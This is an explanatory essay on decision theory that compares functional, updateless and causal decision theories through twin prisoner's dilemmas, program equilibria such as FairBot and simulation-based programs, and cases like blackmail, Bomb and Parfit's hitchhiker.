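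An evidential version of FDT can still cooperate. Suppose Dorothea thinks that Theodora will match her choice with probability *m*, whichever choice she makes. Then cooperating is worth 3*m* to her, and defecting is worth 2*m* + 5(1 − *m*) = 5 − 3*m*. She cooperates if *m* is above 5/6. Whether the agents cooperate here depends on whether they reason causally or evidentially, which made no difference for algorithmic agents with exact twins.

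### A twin who could be either sister

CDT with SIA keeps the physicalist ontology. Demski, in the MIRI conversation, suggested dividing Garrabrant's ontology axis into three views of the agent, which show where it belongs:

- "I am one instance." The agent evaluates what this instance might do, and averages over the possibilities if it doesn't know which instance it is.
- "I am all my instances." The agent evaluates an act as if every instance did it, so it needn't ask where it is.
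- "I am my policy." The agent evaluates a whole mapping from observations to acts.

CDT with SIA identifies the agent with one instance, UDT 1.0 with all its instances, and UDT 1.1 with its policy. The difference between the last two views matters if the twins have different roles. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a dilemma between a guard and an inmate who are twins. On the paper's reading of FDT, an FDT agent considers only what agents with its own history of observations should do. If it could commit in advance, it would choose for both roles together, and might choose differently.

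CDT with SIA therefore belongs in the same cell of Garrabrant's grid as ordinary CDT (physical, causal and updating). It adds only that the agent may not know which physical system it is. In Newcomb's problem, it is easy to overlook that the agent might be the copy in the predictor's head. Neither person mentioned this possibility when one reader of the 2022 argument said that a CDT agent there is deluded in thinking it has no copies, and the contributor replied that the agent might know about the copy but not care, because the two are causally isolated.

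Suppose that neither twin in the dilemma can tell whether she is Dorothea or Theodora. Both sisters certainly exist and each chooses once, so SIA and SSA both assign each possibility a credence of 1/2. A causal agent's choice then depends on whose payoff she cares about.

If both sisters act for Dorothea's payoff, cooperating costs 2 if the agent is Dorothea and gains 3 if she is Theodora. The causal advantage of cooperating is

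0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = +0.5

so she cooperates. An updateless agent reaches the same conclusion. If each sister cooperates with probability *p*, Dorothea expects 2 + 3*p* − 2*p* = 2 + *p*, which is highest at *p* = 1. Its slope is 1, twice the causal advantage, because there are two choices.

But if each sister cares only about her own payoff, cooperating costs the agent 2 whichever sister she is:

0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−2) = −2

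She defects, and both sisters get 2. A UDT agent still cooperates. Dorothea and Theodora each have an expected payoff of 2 + *p*, so an agent that compares policies doesn't need to know which payoff is its own.

| What each twin cares about | Effect of cooperating if she is Dorothea | Effect if she is Theodora | Causal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorothea's payoff | −2 | +3 | +0.5 |
| Her own payoff | −2 | −2 | −2 |
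| The sum of both payoffs | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The theorem that every ex ante optimal policy is a CDT+SIA policy doesn't cover selfish twins, because it assumes a single utility function but the twins value the same outcome differently. If Dorothea cooperates and Theodora defects, Dorothea gets 0 and Theodora gets 5. In the proof, Dorothea's loss of 2 from her own cooperation and her gain of 3 from Theodora's add up to 1, the slope of Dorothea's payoff. A selfish causal agent replaces Dorothea's gain of 3 with Theodora's loss of 2, so the sum is −4, which isn't the slope of either sister's payoff.

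A selfish causal agent would still defect under a different rule for self-locating beliefs, because cooperating looks worse by 2 in both positions, whatever credence she gives to each. The case of Dorothea and the drugged Theodora avoided this difficulty only because Dorothea counted her own prison sentence even when she imagined being in Theodora's place.

Whether two instances share a utility function depends on the case. Two fundraisers for the same charity have the same goal, whichever of them collects the money, but two prisoners usually have different goals. Exact copies of Dai's original UDT program share preferences about the world as a whole. A selfish version would need a goal that refers to the particular copy running, and its copies would then rank the same outcome differently.

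One can also get twins to cooperate by changing what they care about. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) suggests this as an alternative to FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his version of the dilemma, a prisoner called Twinky and her clone each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. If Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, silence is better than confessing when the clone is silent and equally good when the clone confesses. Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others.

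With these payoffs, Dorothea doesn't have to care about her sister quite as much as about herself to cooperate. If she gives Theodora's payoff a weight of *w*, cooperating is worth 3*w* − 2, so she cooperates if *w* is above 2/3. She also doesn't need to be uncertain about who she is, though that uncertainty is essential if both sisters act for Dorothea alone. In that case, if each learned her name, Dorothea would defect and Theodora would cooperate, giving Dorothea 5. Causal and updateless agents would agree on this too, since they would still be maximizing a single payoff.

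### When two systems run the same algorithm

The algorithmic ontology requires some way to tell which physical systems run the agent's algorithm. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that no fact settles this. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that gives the same outputs, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The foreign calculator might work out the sum and then report its negative, which would mean the two run different algorithms. Or people in the foreign land might use the minus sign for positive numbers, so that the calculators differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical processes, and that which algorithms they run depends on how we interpret their outputs.

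If he is right, even a predictor who simulates the agent runs the same algorithm only under some interpretations. FDT would recommend one-boxing under these and two-boxing under others. A looser definition of "same algorithm" would include too much. Most accounts of computation allow many mappings between physical states and the steps of an algorithm, so some part of the US economy might match the agent's decision process. The agent would then have to imagine that part of the economy changing along with its choice.

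MacAskill also describes a series of predictors, each slightly more sophisticated than the last. The first looks only at the agent's nationality, in a world where Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. This predictor isn't running the agent's algorithm, so FDT recommends two-boxing. The final predictor simulates the agent in full, so at some point in the series FDT has to switch to one-boxing. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change in the predictor could make such a difference.

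A causal agent with SIA also switches from two-boxing to one-boxing at some point. If a predictor simulates the agent with some probability and otherwise guesses, the agent one-boxes only when that probability is high enough. But the two options are equally good at the switching point, so a tiny change in the predictor changes their values only slightly. If sameness of algorithm were all or nothing, the same tiny change could make the value that an FDT agent assigns to one-boxing jump by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

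CDT with SIA still has some of the problem of interpretation, since it requires counting the instances that have the agent's observation. A functionalist who is unsure which algorithm a computer runs may also be unsure whether an agent could be a simulation on that computer. This uncertainty doesn't arise for Dorothea and Theodora, who are both plainly people with a choice to make.

Schwarz has a different complaint about FDT. An FDT agent has to suppose that a mathematical function returns something other than its actual output, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out what would follow. Schwarz asks why the agent couldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which is an ordinary possibility and involves no false mathematics.

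A defender of FDT has responded to MacAskill with a version called "pragmatic FDT", which doesn't try to define when two algorithms are really the same. It counts them as equivalent only if someone can establish a translation between their inputs and outputs. For the two calculators, the translation is to add or remove the minus sign. The agent decides in four steps:

1. Find the best act according to CDT, and its expected utility.
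2. Look for likely translations between its own decision process and other parts of the world.
3. For each translation, find the policy that would be best if the other process followed suit. Allow for the chance that the translation is false and the world behaves as CDT expects.
4. Follow the best policy found this way if it beats the CDT act, and otherwise do the CDT act.

Suppose Dorothea thinks that Theodora will make the same choice as her with probability *q*, and will otherwise defect. Cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting, the act CDT recommends, is worth 2, so Dorothea cooperates if *q* is above 2/3. She only needs to show that they will both cooperate or both defect, not that their minds match in every detail.

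To establish a translation, an agent might compare two programs' code, or feed them many inputs and look for one where their outputs differ. The agent could check a supposed predictor with randomised trials. An agent's genes would fail such a test because they don't change with its decision, so pragmatic FDT doesn't lead to genetic decision theory. The US economy would be ruled out too, unless somebody found a translation the agent could use.

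The defender accepts that the theory's advice changes along MacAskill's series of predictors, because an agent can gain from a translation only where one exists. The advice may change twice, since an agent able to recognise a simulation would go back to two-boxing in reality.

Pragmatic FDT is a good answer to the puzzle about calculators. People can investigate whether two processes match under a particular translation, and can be more or less confident that they do. But the theory doesn't give a causal decision theorist a reason to cooperate. She can accept the translation and be sure that Theodora's choice will match hers, but still deny the third step's assumption that her choice determines Theodora's.

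### Metaphysics before decision theory

Defenders of FDT could try to justify this assumption directly. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a LessWrong post of July 2026, urges them to state what they think an agent is before arguing about how it should choose. Its writer says that people generally agree that one should make oneself into an FDT agent in advance, if one can. They disagree about an agent that faces a predictor without ever having had the chance to plan. The post offers three ways to make sense of FDT's advice to this agent:

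- Other branches of reality exist, and the agent's choice makes a difference there.
- The choice changes the past, or makes the agent's present situation impossible.
- The agent might be the abstract computation itself, outside the physical world.

The writer sympathizes with such claims but complains that the FDT paper is presented as needing no metaphysics, even though Garrabrant and Bensinger both say it was mainly about the algorithmic ontology. Dai replied that he had stated his assumptions explicitly in his first post on UDT, and had left open whether the mathematical structures the agent cares about exist physically.

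Some readers thought the post required too much. One said that a person with ordinary metaphysical views could simply believe an act is good if it belongs to the best strategy. Another pointed out that CDT agents in a deterministic world also consider acts they will never perform, and nobody accuses them of believing in impossible worlds. The writer answered that believing one's own situation might be impossible is a far bigger step.

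The readers are right that an agent can follow the best strategy without any view about other realities. But Dorothea may want to know why she should judge her act by the strategy it belongs to when she can't affect Theodora's choice. If her reason is that she and Theodora are the same computation, she is making a claim about what she is. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a companion post, quotes Paul Christiano's suggestion that academic and LessWrong decision theorists disagree partly about what decision theory is for. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the series that contains both posts, starts with a "commitment theory" meant to give the same practical advice as LessWrong's decision theories without unusual metaphysics, and ends by arguing that the unusual metaphysics is true.

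The post on metaphysics makes an exception for predictors who simulate the agent in detail, because the agent might then be in the simulation. That possibility gives a causal agent with SIA its reason to one-box. The exception doesn't cover selfish twins who know their own names, since Dorothea can be sure that she isn't Theodora and that Theodora's payoff isn't hers. If Dorothea should still cooperate, it must be either because her choice is evidence of her sister's or because she is something more than the woman in one of the rooms.

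## Cooperation between agents who predict each other

Dorothea can't affect Theodora's choice, but she might be able to predict it. Suppose she simulates her sister and then does whatever the simulation does. If Theodora knows this, she has a good reason to cooperate. But if Theodora uses the same method, the simulated Theodora must simulate Dorothea, who must simulate Theodora, and so on, so neither sister ever chooses. The predictor in Newcomb's problem avoids this regress because the agent doesn't try to predict the predictor.

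### Programs that read each other

Game theorists study mutual prediction by having programs play for the players. In a program game, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then chooses an act. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard studied such games in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004.

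All three proposed the same program for the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. With the twins' payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 2, two copies of the program earn 3 each, and a player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 2. The programs only compare text, so there is no regress. However, an extra space in one of them makes both defect.

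Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that simulates its opponent but still finishes:

1. With some small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, simulate the opponent's program playing against this one, and copy what it does.

When two of these programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations within simulations. The chance that a chain is still running after *n* instances is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the chain halts with probability 1. The average number of instances, N, satisfies N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, because the first instance starts another such chain with probability 1 − ε. N is therefore 1/ε, which is ten if ε is 0.1.

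The last instance in the chain cooperates without simulating the other program. The instance that simulated it copies that move, as does each earlier instance, back to the real program. The two programs therefore always cooperate, although each has only a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation.

Against a program that always defects, the ε-program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection. The defector earns

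5ε + 2(1 − ε) = 2 + 3ε

which is no more than 3 if ε is at most 1/3. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. A program that defects with probability *d* earns 3 − (1 − 3ε)*d*, so if ε is at most 1/3, no value of *d* beats full cooperation. The limit depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses 3, 0, 4 and 1, for which ε can be as high as 2/3.

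### The chance of being the simulation

A causal agent that plays against the ε-program arrives at the same limit. Suppose Theodora leaves her choice to the program, which simulates Dorothea exactly, and that the simulated Dorothea cares about the real one's payoff. The real Dorothea chooses once, and the simulated one chooses 1 − ε times on average. With SIA, Dorothea's credence in being simulated is (1 − ε)/(2 − ε). Cooperating gains 3 if she is simulated and costs 2 if she is real, so its causal advantage is

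[3(1 − ε) − 2] / (2 − ε) = (1 − 3ε) / (2 − ε)

This is positive when ε is below 1/3. With SSA, her credence in being simulated would be only (1 − ε)/2, and she would cooperate only if ε were below 1/5.

Oesterheld describes a stranger case in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan (Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*). A player chooses at random from a list of programs. Program 0 always cooperates, program 1 cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with program 0, program 2 cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with program 1, and so on. Suppose Dorothea knows about the list and is facing program 0. Program 0 will cooperate whatever she does, which gives her a reason to defect, but she might be in a simulation that program 1 is running to check whether she cooperates with program 0.

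If the list is endless and the player picks program *k* with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ, the real Dorothea faces program 0 with probability ε and a simulated Dorothea faces it with probability ε(1 − ε). The ratio of these probabilities is again 1 : (1 − ε), so she should cooperate if ε is below 1/3. As with the glass boxes in Newcomb's problem, seeing what the other party has done doesn't tell her whether she is real or simulated.

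### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

Mutual cooperation is one of many possible equilibria, so the players' ability to predict each other doesn't determine how they divide the gains. Tennenholtz proved that programs that compare text can sustain any set of average payoffs that the players could reach by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least what she could secure if the others tried to punish her as much as possible. For the twins, that minimum is 2. One program could therefore always cooperate while the other cooperated 80% of the time, for payoffs of 2.4 and 3.4.

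Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, ask whether programs that simulate each other can sustain the same range of outcomes. The original ε-program can't simply be extended to three players. If every instance simulated both opponents with probability 1 − ε and otherwise cooperated outright, new simulations would tend to start faster than existing ones ended. With ε at 0.1, the chance of ever finishing would be one in nine.

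In their solution, each program starts by drawing a random number of "time steps", which sets how deep its simulations will go. It then simulates every program at each earlier step, controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive so that they draw fewer steps and the process must end. The program can also respond to the whole simulated history, like a player in a repeated game, and punish whoever defected first. A simulated program can't tell how many steps come after its own, so it can't tell that it is simulated.

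If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain every outcome in which each player gets more than her guaranteed minimum. Without a shared source, they cannot sustain some of these outcomes. In an example with three pirates and 30 gold pieces, each pirate gets 10 if all cooperate. If only one defects, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. The other two can prevent this if they both hire a lawyer, and then everyone gets 9.

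Suppose one pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. The other programs can detect this by simulation, but they use separate random numbers, so each hires the lawyer at most three quarters of the time, independently of the other and of whether the first pirate really defects. Both hire the lawyer with probability 9/16. When they don't, the first pirate averages ¾ × 14 + ¼ × 10 = 13. Her expected share is therefore

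9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75

which is more than she would get by cooperating. If the others punish her by defecting instead, she still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that, with separate random numbers, no programs that learn about each other only through simulation can sustain full cooperation among these pirates, provided the programs can't punish each other by refusing to halt.

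The twins don't have this problem. Each sister's payoff is the sum of one contribution from her own choice and one from her twin's, and separate random numbers are enough in games of this type.

### Cooperation by proof

A program can also predict its opponent without running it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. The proof must use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as these axioms prove only truths, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

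Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Vladimir Slepnev showed this using a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. The result isn't obvious, because mutual defection seems as consistent with their rule as mutual cooperation.

Write □P for "P is provable". Löb's theorem states:

If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

One might expect a system to prove □P → P for every statement P, since this says only that a proof of P would be reliable. According to the theorem, it can do so only for statements that it can prove anyway. The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose the system proves □P → P. It can then reason as follows:

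1. If L is provable, then □L → P is also provable, because L is equivalent to it.
2. If L is provable, then □L is provable too, because the system can check the proof of L.
3. So if L is provable, P is provable, and therefore P is true, by the assumption that □P → P.
4. Step 3 establishes □L → P, which is equivalent to L. The system has now proved L, so it can also prove □L, and P follows.

Now let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. By the definition of FairBot, a proof of A makes the second program cooperate, and a proof of B makes the first one cooperate:

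□A → B and □B → A

If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both programs cooperate. The system can therefore prove

□(A and B) → (A and B)

By Löb's theorem, it proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and they both cooperate.

Whether the programs cooperate depends on what they try to prove about each other. Oesterheld points out in the interview with Filan that the argument doesn't rely on cooperation being the better outcome. If two programs each defect when they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, the same reasoning shows that both defect. Filan compares this to choosing which self-fulfilling prophecy to set up.

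No real program can search through every possible proof, but Andrew Critch has shown that the argument still works if each program considers only proofs up to some length, provided the limit is high enough. The two FairBots can have different limits and be written in different programming languages. They can even use different axioms if those have enough in common.

Oesterheld shows that FairBot and the ε-program also cooperate with each other. The ε-program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so if FairBot cooperates, the ε-program does too. If the ε-program provably cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and therefore so does the ε-program. By Löb's theorem, it is then provable that the ε-program cooperates, so FairBot cooperates as well.

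Both programs also cooperate with an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, even though defecting would gain them 2. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault, and compare it to someone with a cold infecting friends to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. This could be a mistake against Oesterheld's random list of programs, because program 1 punishes any program that takes advantage of program 0.

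### Causal and logical reasons to cooperate

Simulation and proof seem to give an agent different kinds of reasons to cooperate, though neither Barasz and colleagues nor Oesterheld's note on compatibility discusses whether they do. When Theodora's program simulates Dorothea, the simulated choice causes the program's real choice. Someone who thinks of an agent as one physical system can accept this as a reason to cooperate, because Dorothea might be the simulation whose choice has that effect.

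The proof that two FairBots cooperate uses the rule that each follows, without tracing either program's search step by step. If Theodora's program reasons about Dorothea in this way, it doesn't create a second Dorothea, so there is only one instance of her to count. Under SIA, Dorothea is then certain that she is real, and as a causal agent she defects.

On the algorithmic view, Dorothea is the computation that the proof is about. If that computation returned "defect", no sound system could prove that it returned "cooperate", so she can regard her choice as determining what Theodora's program can prove. An evidential agent can cooperate without adopting this view, because her cooperation is good evidence that the proof exists. Barasz and colleagues say that philosophical alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired their work, and they compare exchanging source code to Newcomb's problem.

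A causal agent can treat a twin who resembles her as a place where she might be, with a weight that depends on how the twin responds to a small change in her policy. These weights don't extend easily to FairBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with a probability of 99.9%, FairBot may find no proof and defect. Its behaviour then changes abruptly at the policy being tested, so there is no slope from which to calculate a weight.

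The line between simulation and proof isn't always sharp, because a program could prove what Dorothea will do by writing out every step of her reasoning. A functionalist might count such a proof as another instance of her. But it is hard to say that she could find herself inside a short proof that relies only on her general rule.

### Before and after the program is read

The programs' cooperation doesn't show that a rational agent should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because the players in a program game choose before their opponents read anything. If Dorothea knows that Theodora has submitted FairBot, submitting a program that provably cooperates will cause FairBot to cooperate and earn her 3, while submitting one that defects will earn her 2. CDT therefore recommends the cooperative program, even if she is certain where she is. The program needn't follow a decision theory, and as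 Filan notes, the simplest programs don't calculate expected utility.

The theories disagree if Dorothea is herself the program, and has to choose an act after her opponent has read her code.

| Dorothea's choice | CDT, if she is sure she is real | CDT with SIA | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which program to submit against FairBot | One that cooperates | One that cooperates | One that cooperates |
| How to act against an ε-program with ε below 1/3 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
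| How to act after FairBot has read her code | Defects | Defects | Cooperates, if FairBot can prove that she will |

In the last case, a causal Dorothea earns 2, because FairBot finds no proof that she will cooperate. She may wish she had been a different program, but she can no longer change that. A UDT agent chooses as if it were still deciding which program to submit.

Even when players choose their programs in advance, ordinary game theory doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player gains by submitting something else. Each player needs some reason to expect the other to submit a program that responds to cooperation.

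### Similar agents and poor predictions

Resemblance alone isn't enough for either method. Suppose Theodora's program simulates someone who is like Dorothea but not identical to her, and who makes the same choice with probability *m*, whatever Dorothea chooses. Cooperating is then the better policy if

3(1 − ε)(2*m* − 1) > 2

If ε is tiny, this threshold is 5/6, the same as for an evidential agent with an imperfect twin. If ε is 0.1, *m* must be above about 0.87. But if Dorothea can notice the differences, she knows that she isn't the person in the simulation, and her causal reason disappears however closely their choices agree.

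Small errors can also build up along a chain of simulations. Suppose two ε-programs meet, and each instance that copies a simulation gets the act wrong with probability *e*. The probability *c* that a program cooperates satisfies

c = ε + (1 − ε)[(1 − e)c + e(1 − c)]

With *e* at 1% and ε at 0.1, the programs each cooperate about 92% of the time. If ε is 0.01, the rate falls to 67%, because the average chain is ten times as long. The rate approaches 50% as ε approaches zero. A small ε protects against defectors, but it requires more computation and much more accurate copying.

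Programs that judge each other by superficial features do worse. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which many entries searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

Whether a proof-based program cooperates depends on whether it can analyse its opponent, not on how similar the two are. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written very differently, but a FairBot will defect against a cooperative program that it can't prove anything about. Cooper and colleagues give a large neural network as an example of an opponent whose behaviour may be impossible to prove. The ε-program can still deal with such an opponent because it only has to run the opponent's program.

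People can't exchange source code, and they can read each other far less well than either method requires. Barasz and colleagues think governments and corporations may be closer to the programs they study, but don't think applying their theorems there would be straightforward either. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma.

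## Acting against what one seems to know

A UDT agent still cooperates after FairBot has read its code and settled on cooperating, even though the agent could then gain 2 by defecting. The main objection to UDT and FDT is that they require such sacrifices even when the agent can see that it will get nothing in return. Critics have built cases that make the sacrifice as large as possible.

### Blackmail and procreation

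In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone whose indiscretion would ruin him if it became public. A blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and usually leaves everyone else alone. The victim is certain he will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone.

Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, and the blackmailer mispredicts people with probability *e*. Someone whose policy is to pay loses $1 with probability 1 − *e*. Someone whose policy is to refuse receives a demand only by mistake, and so loses $100,000 with probability *e*. Refusing is the better policy if *e* is below about one in 100,000, and a victim who follows FDT then refuses and accepts ruin.

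Schwarz calls such recommendations insane, because the blackmail has already happened and the victim can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises, but he thinks one can get the benefits of refusing without FDT. If the victim is so proud that he would rather face ruin than give in, then under CDT he should refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone.

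In Schwarz's other case, Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make his life miserable, but he would rather have a miserable life than none. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Suppose a miserable life is worth 1 to him, a childless life 10 and not existing 0. Let *c* be the probability that his father would have made the same choice as him, whichever it was, and assume that his father would otherwise have had children. A policy of remaining childless is then worth 10(1 − *c*) and a policy of having children is worth 1, so having children is better if *c* is above 0.9.

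One of Schwarz's readers objected that the father can't have faced quite the same choice, because if every ancestor had reasoned this way, the first would have had no father to worry about and so would have remained childless. Schwarz answered that the man only needs reason to *believe* that his father's choice was the same. Another reader thought the comparison with CDT was unfair, because a causal agent in this case can have a good life and an FDT agent can't.

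A causal agent with SIA would remain childless even if he were unsure whether he was the father or the son. Children would make his life miserable either way, and a selfish father gains nothing from his son's existence. As with the selfish twins, the theorem doesn't apply, because father and son want different things.

### A bomb in plain view

MacAskill's case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* has higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person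 in the universe, so its choice can't affect its reputation.

CDT and EDT both recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and the predictor would have left the box empty. MacAskill thinks this breaks a basic rule he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that is certain of the state of the world and of each act's outcome should choose the act with the highest utility. If someone replies that nobody is ever completely certain of such things, he thinks one could write a similar rule for near-certainty.

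What a causal agent with SIA would do depends on what the simulation sees. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent reading the note. If the simulation takes Right, the predictor puts the bomb in Left and leaves the note for the real agent. If the simulation takes Left, the predictor does neither, and the real agent takes the empty Left box for free.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes Left when it reads the note, and let D be the cost of death in dollars. Ignoring the predictor's tiny error rate, the agent's ex ante utility is

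U(p) = −(1 − p)[pD + 100(1 − p)]

The first factor is the chance that the simulation takes Right. The bracketed term is the real agent's expected loss in that case. Always taking Right is worth −$100 and always taking Left is worth $0, so UDT picks *p* = 1.

SIA weights the simulation and the real agent in the ratio 1 : (1 − p). Taking Left in the simulation saves the real agent the whole loss in the bracket, while taking Left in reality costs D − 100. The weighted advantage of Left is

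[pD + 100(1 − p)] − (1 − p)(D − 100) = 200(1 − p) − D(1 − 2p)

An agent that expects to take Right sets *p* = 0 and thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated. Left would save the agent $100 if it is simulated but kill it if it is real. The advantage of Left is 200 − D, so the agent takes Right and pays.

An agent that expects to take Left sets *p* = 1. A real agent with this policy would never see the note, so the agent concludes that it is in the simulation. If it took Right there, the real agent would find a bomb in Left and, following its policy, take Left anyway. Left is now better by D, so the agent takes it. A third stable policy, just below *p* = 1/2, is the worst of the three. If D is a million dollars, the three policies compare as follows.

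| Chance of taking Left | Credence in being real | Ex ante utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | −$100 |
| Just under 1/2 | About 1/3 | About −$250,000 |
| 1 | 0 | $0 |

An agent who thinks she might be the simulation is therefore permitted, but not required, to take Left. If the blackmailer in Schwarz's blackmail case simulates his victims reading the demand, the case gives the same equation, with ruin in place of death and $1 in place of $100, so paying and refusing are both stable.

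Right is stable because the stakes are so large. If Left held a $150 fine instead of a bomb, the advantage of Left would be 50 + 100*p*, which is positive for every *p*, so a causal agent could only settle on Left. Restoring the predictor's errors changes little. A policy of taking Left then has an expected loss of D/10²⁴, which is less than $100 unless death is worse than losing about $10²⁶.

The result depends on the assumption about the note. A commenter under MacAskill's post pointed out that his description leaves open whether the simulated agent sees a bomb. If it sees an empty Left box and no note, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb, which costs nothing unless the predictor errs. A UDT agent that saw the bomb would then take Right, as MacAskill wants. The two sides disagree only if the predictor's decision depends on what the agent would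 do in front of a bomb.

### An agent that knows it is real

Critics can stipulate that the agent knows it is not being simulated. MacAskill's agent is meant to be certain of what its acts will cause, and an agent that is certain it will burn must be certain that it is real. When a reader argued that Schwarz's victim might be a hypothetical version of himself, Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version, and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. If the predictor never ran a simulation, SIA gives the agent no reason to doubt that it is real.

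The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes this argument against FDT in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 essay, stipulating that the agent is conscious and the simulation isn't. A commenter answered that the agent could then tell itself apart from the simulation, which would make the prediction unreliable. That doesn't follow, because an unconscious program could reproduce the agent's reasoning line by line, including the claim to be conscious, and end by taking Right. The agent would then take Right for a good reason, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the agent would be $100 poorer than one who took Left.

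The essay also describes a case where appealing to simulation doesn't make FDT's verdict easier to accept. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you to work out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. If you would, she wakes you. Otherwise, you stay asleep. According to FDT, you should cut off your leg when the thirty years are up, even though your life is no longer at risk.

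Suppose that waking is worth W and the injury costs L, and that the simulation includes the thirty years and cares about the real person. If you would cut off your leg with probability *p*, the weighted advantage of doing it is

1 × (W − pL) − p × L = W − 2pL

If W is more than twice L, this is positive for every *p*, so a causal agent with SIA must cut off its leg too. But it isn't acting against what it knows, because given its policy, it thinks there is an even chance that it is still asleep and that cutting off the leg will wake it. A UDT agent would cut off its leg even if it were certain that it had been awake all along.

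Parfit's hitchhiker is a milder case with the same structure. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $100 once there. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* assigns a loss of 100 units of utility to dying and 1 to paying. If the driver predicts by simulation, the advantage of paying is 100 − 2p, where p is the probability that he pays. This is positive for every p, so paying is the only stable policy. Many people who would refuse to cut off a leg would pay the driver, although both acts come after the benefit they are supposed to secure.

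### Judging the whole problem

The simplest reply in defence of taking Left is that people who would take it almost never meet a bomb. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends FDT by appealing to the link between an agent and a predictor that depend on the same function. Given that link, the chance of taking Left and burning to death is about one in a trillion trillion.

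In the discussion of the 2026 essay, a commenter compared Bomb to a lottery with the same odds, a $100 ticket and a prize of a million dollars. The commenter argued that buying a ticket is foolish, and that it would be odd to call it wise because a story stipulates that this ticket is the winner. Another commenter replied that someone who *knows* the ticket will win should obviously buy it. The comparison therefore supports FDT's critics as much as its defenders.

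Demski, replying under MacAskill's post, defends Left by asking how the agent came to face the choice. He thinks a decision problem should come with a "construction", a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into the situation, and that agents should be judged by how well they handle the whole construction. The description of Bomb includes a predictor and her error rate, which implies that other outcomes were possible. Left is the best response given the probabilities that define the problem.

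MacAskill objects that expected utility under the prior is a poor standard. Suppose I used to think I preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but I have now tasted both and prefer hummus. He argues that, judged by my prior, I should still eat avocado. Demski answers that UDT uses the prior to rank policies, and a policy can respond to what one learns. The policy "eat whichever turned out to taste better" has higher expected utility under the prior than "eat avocado regardless", so the UDT agent eats hummus. Bomb is different because the simulation's choice affects how the real agent fares.

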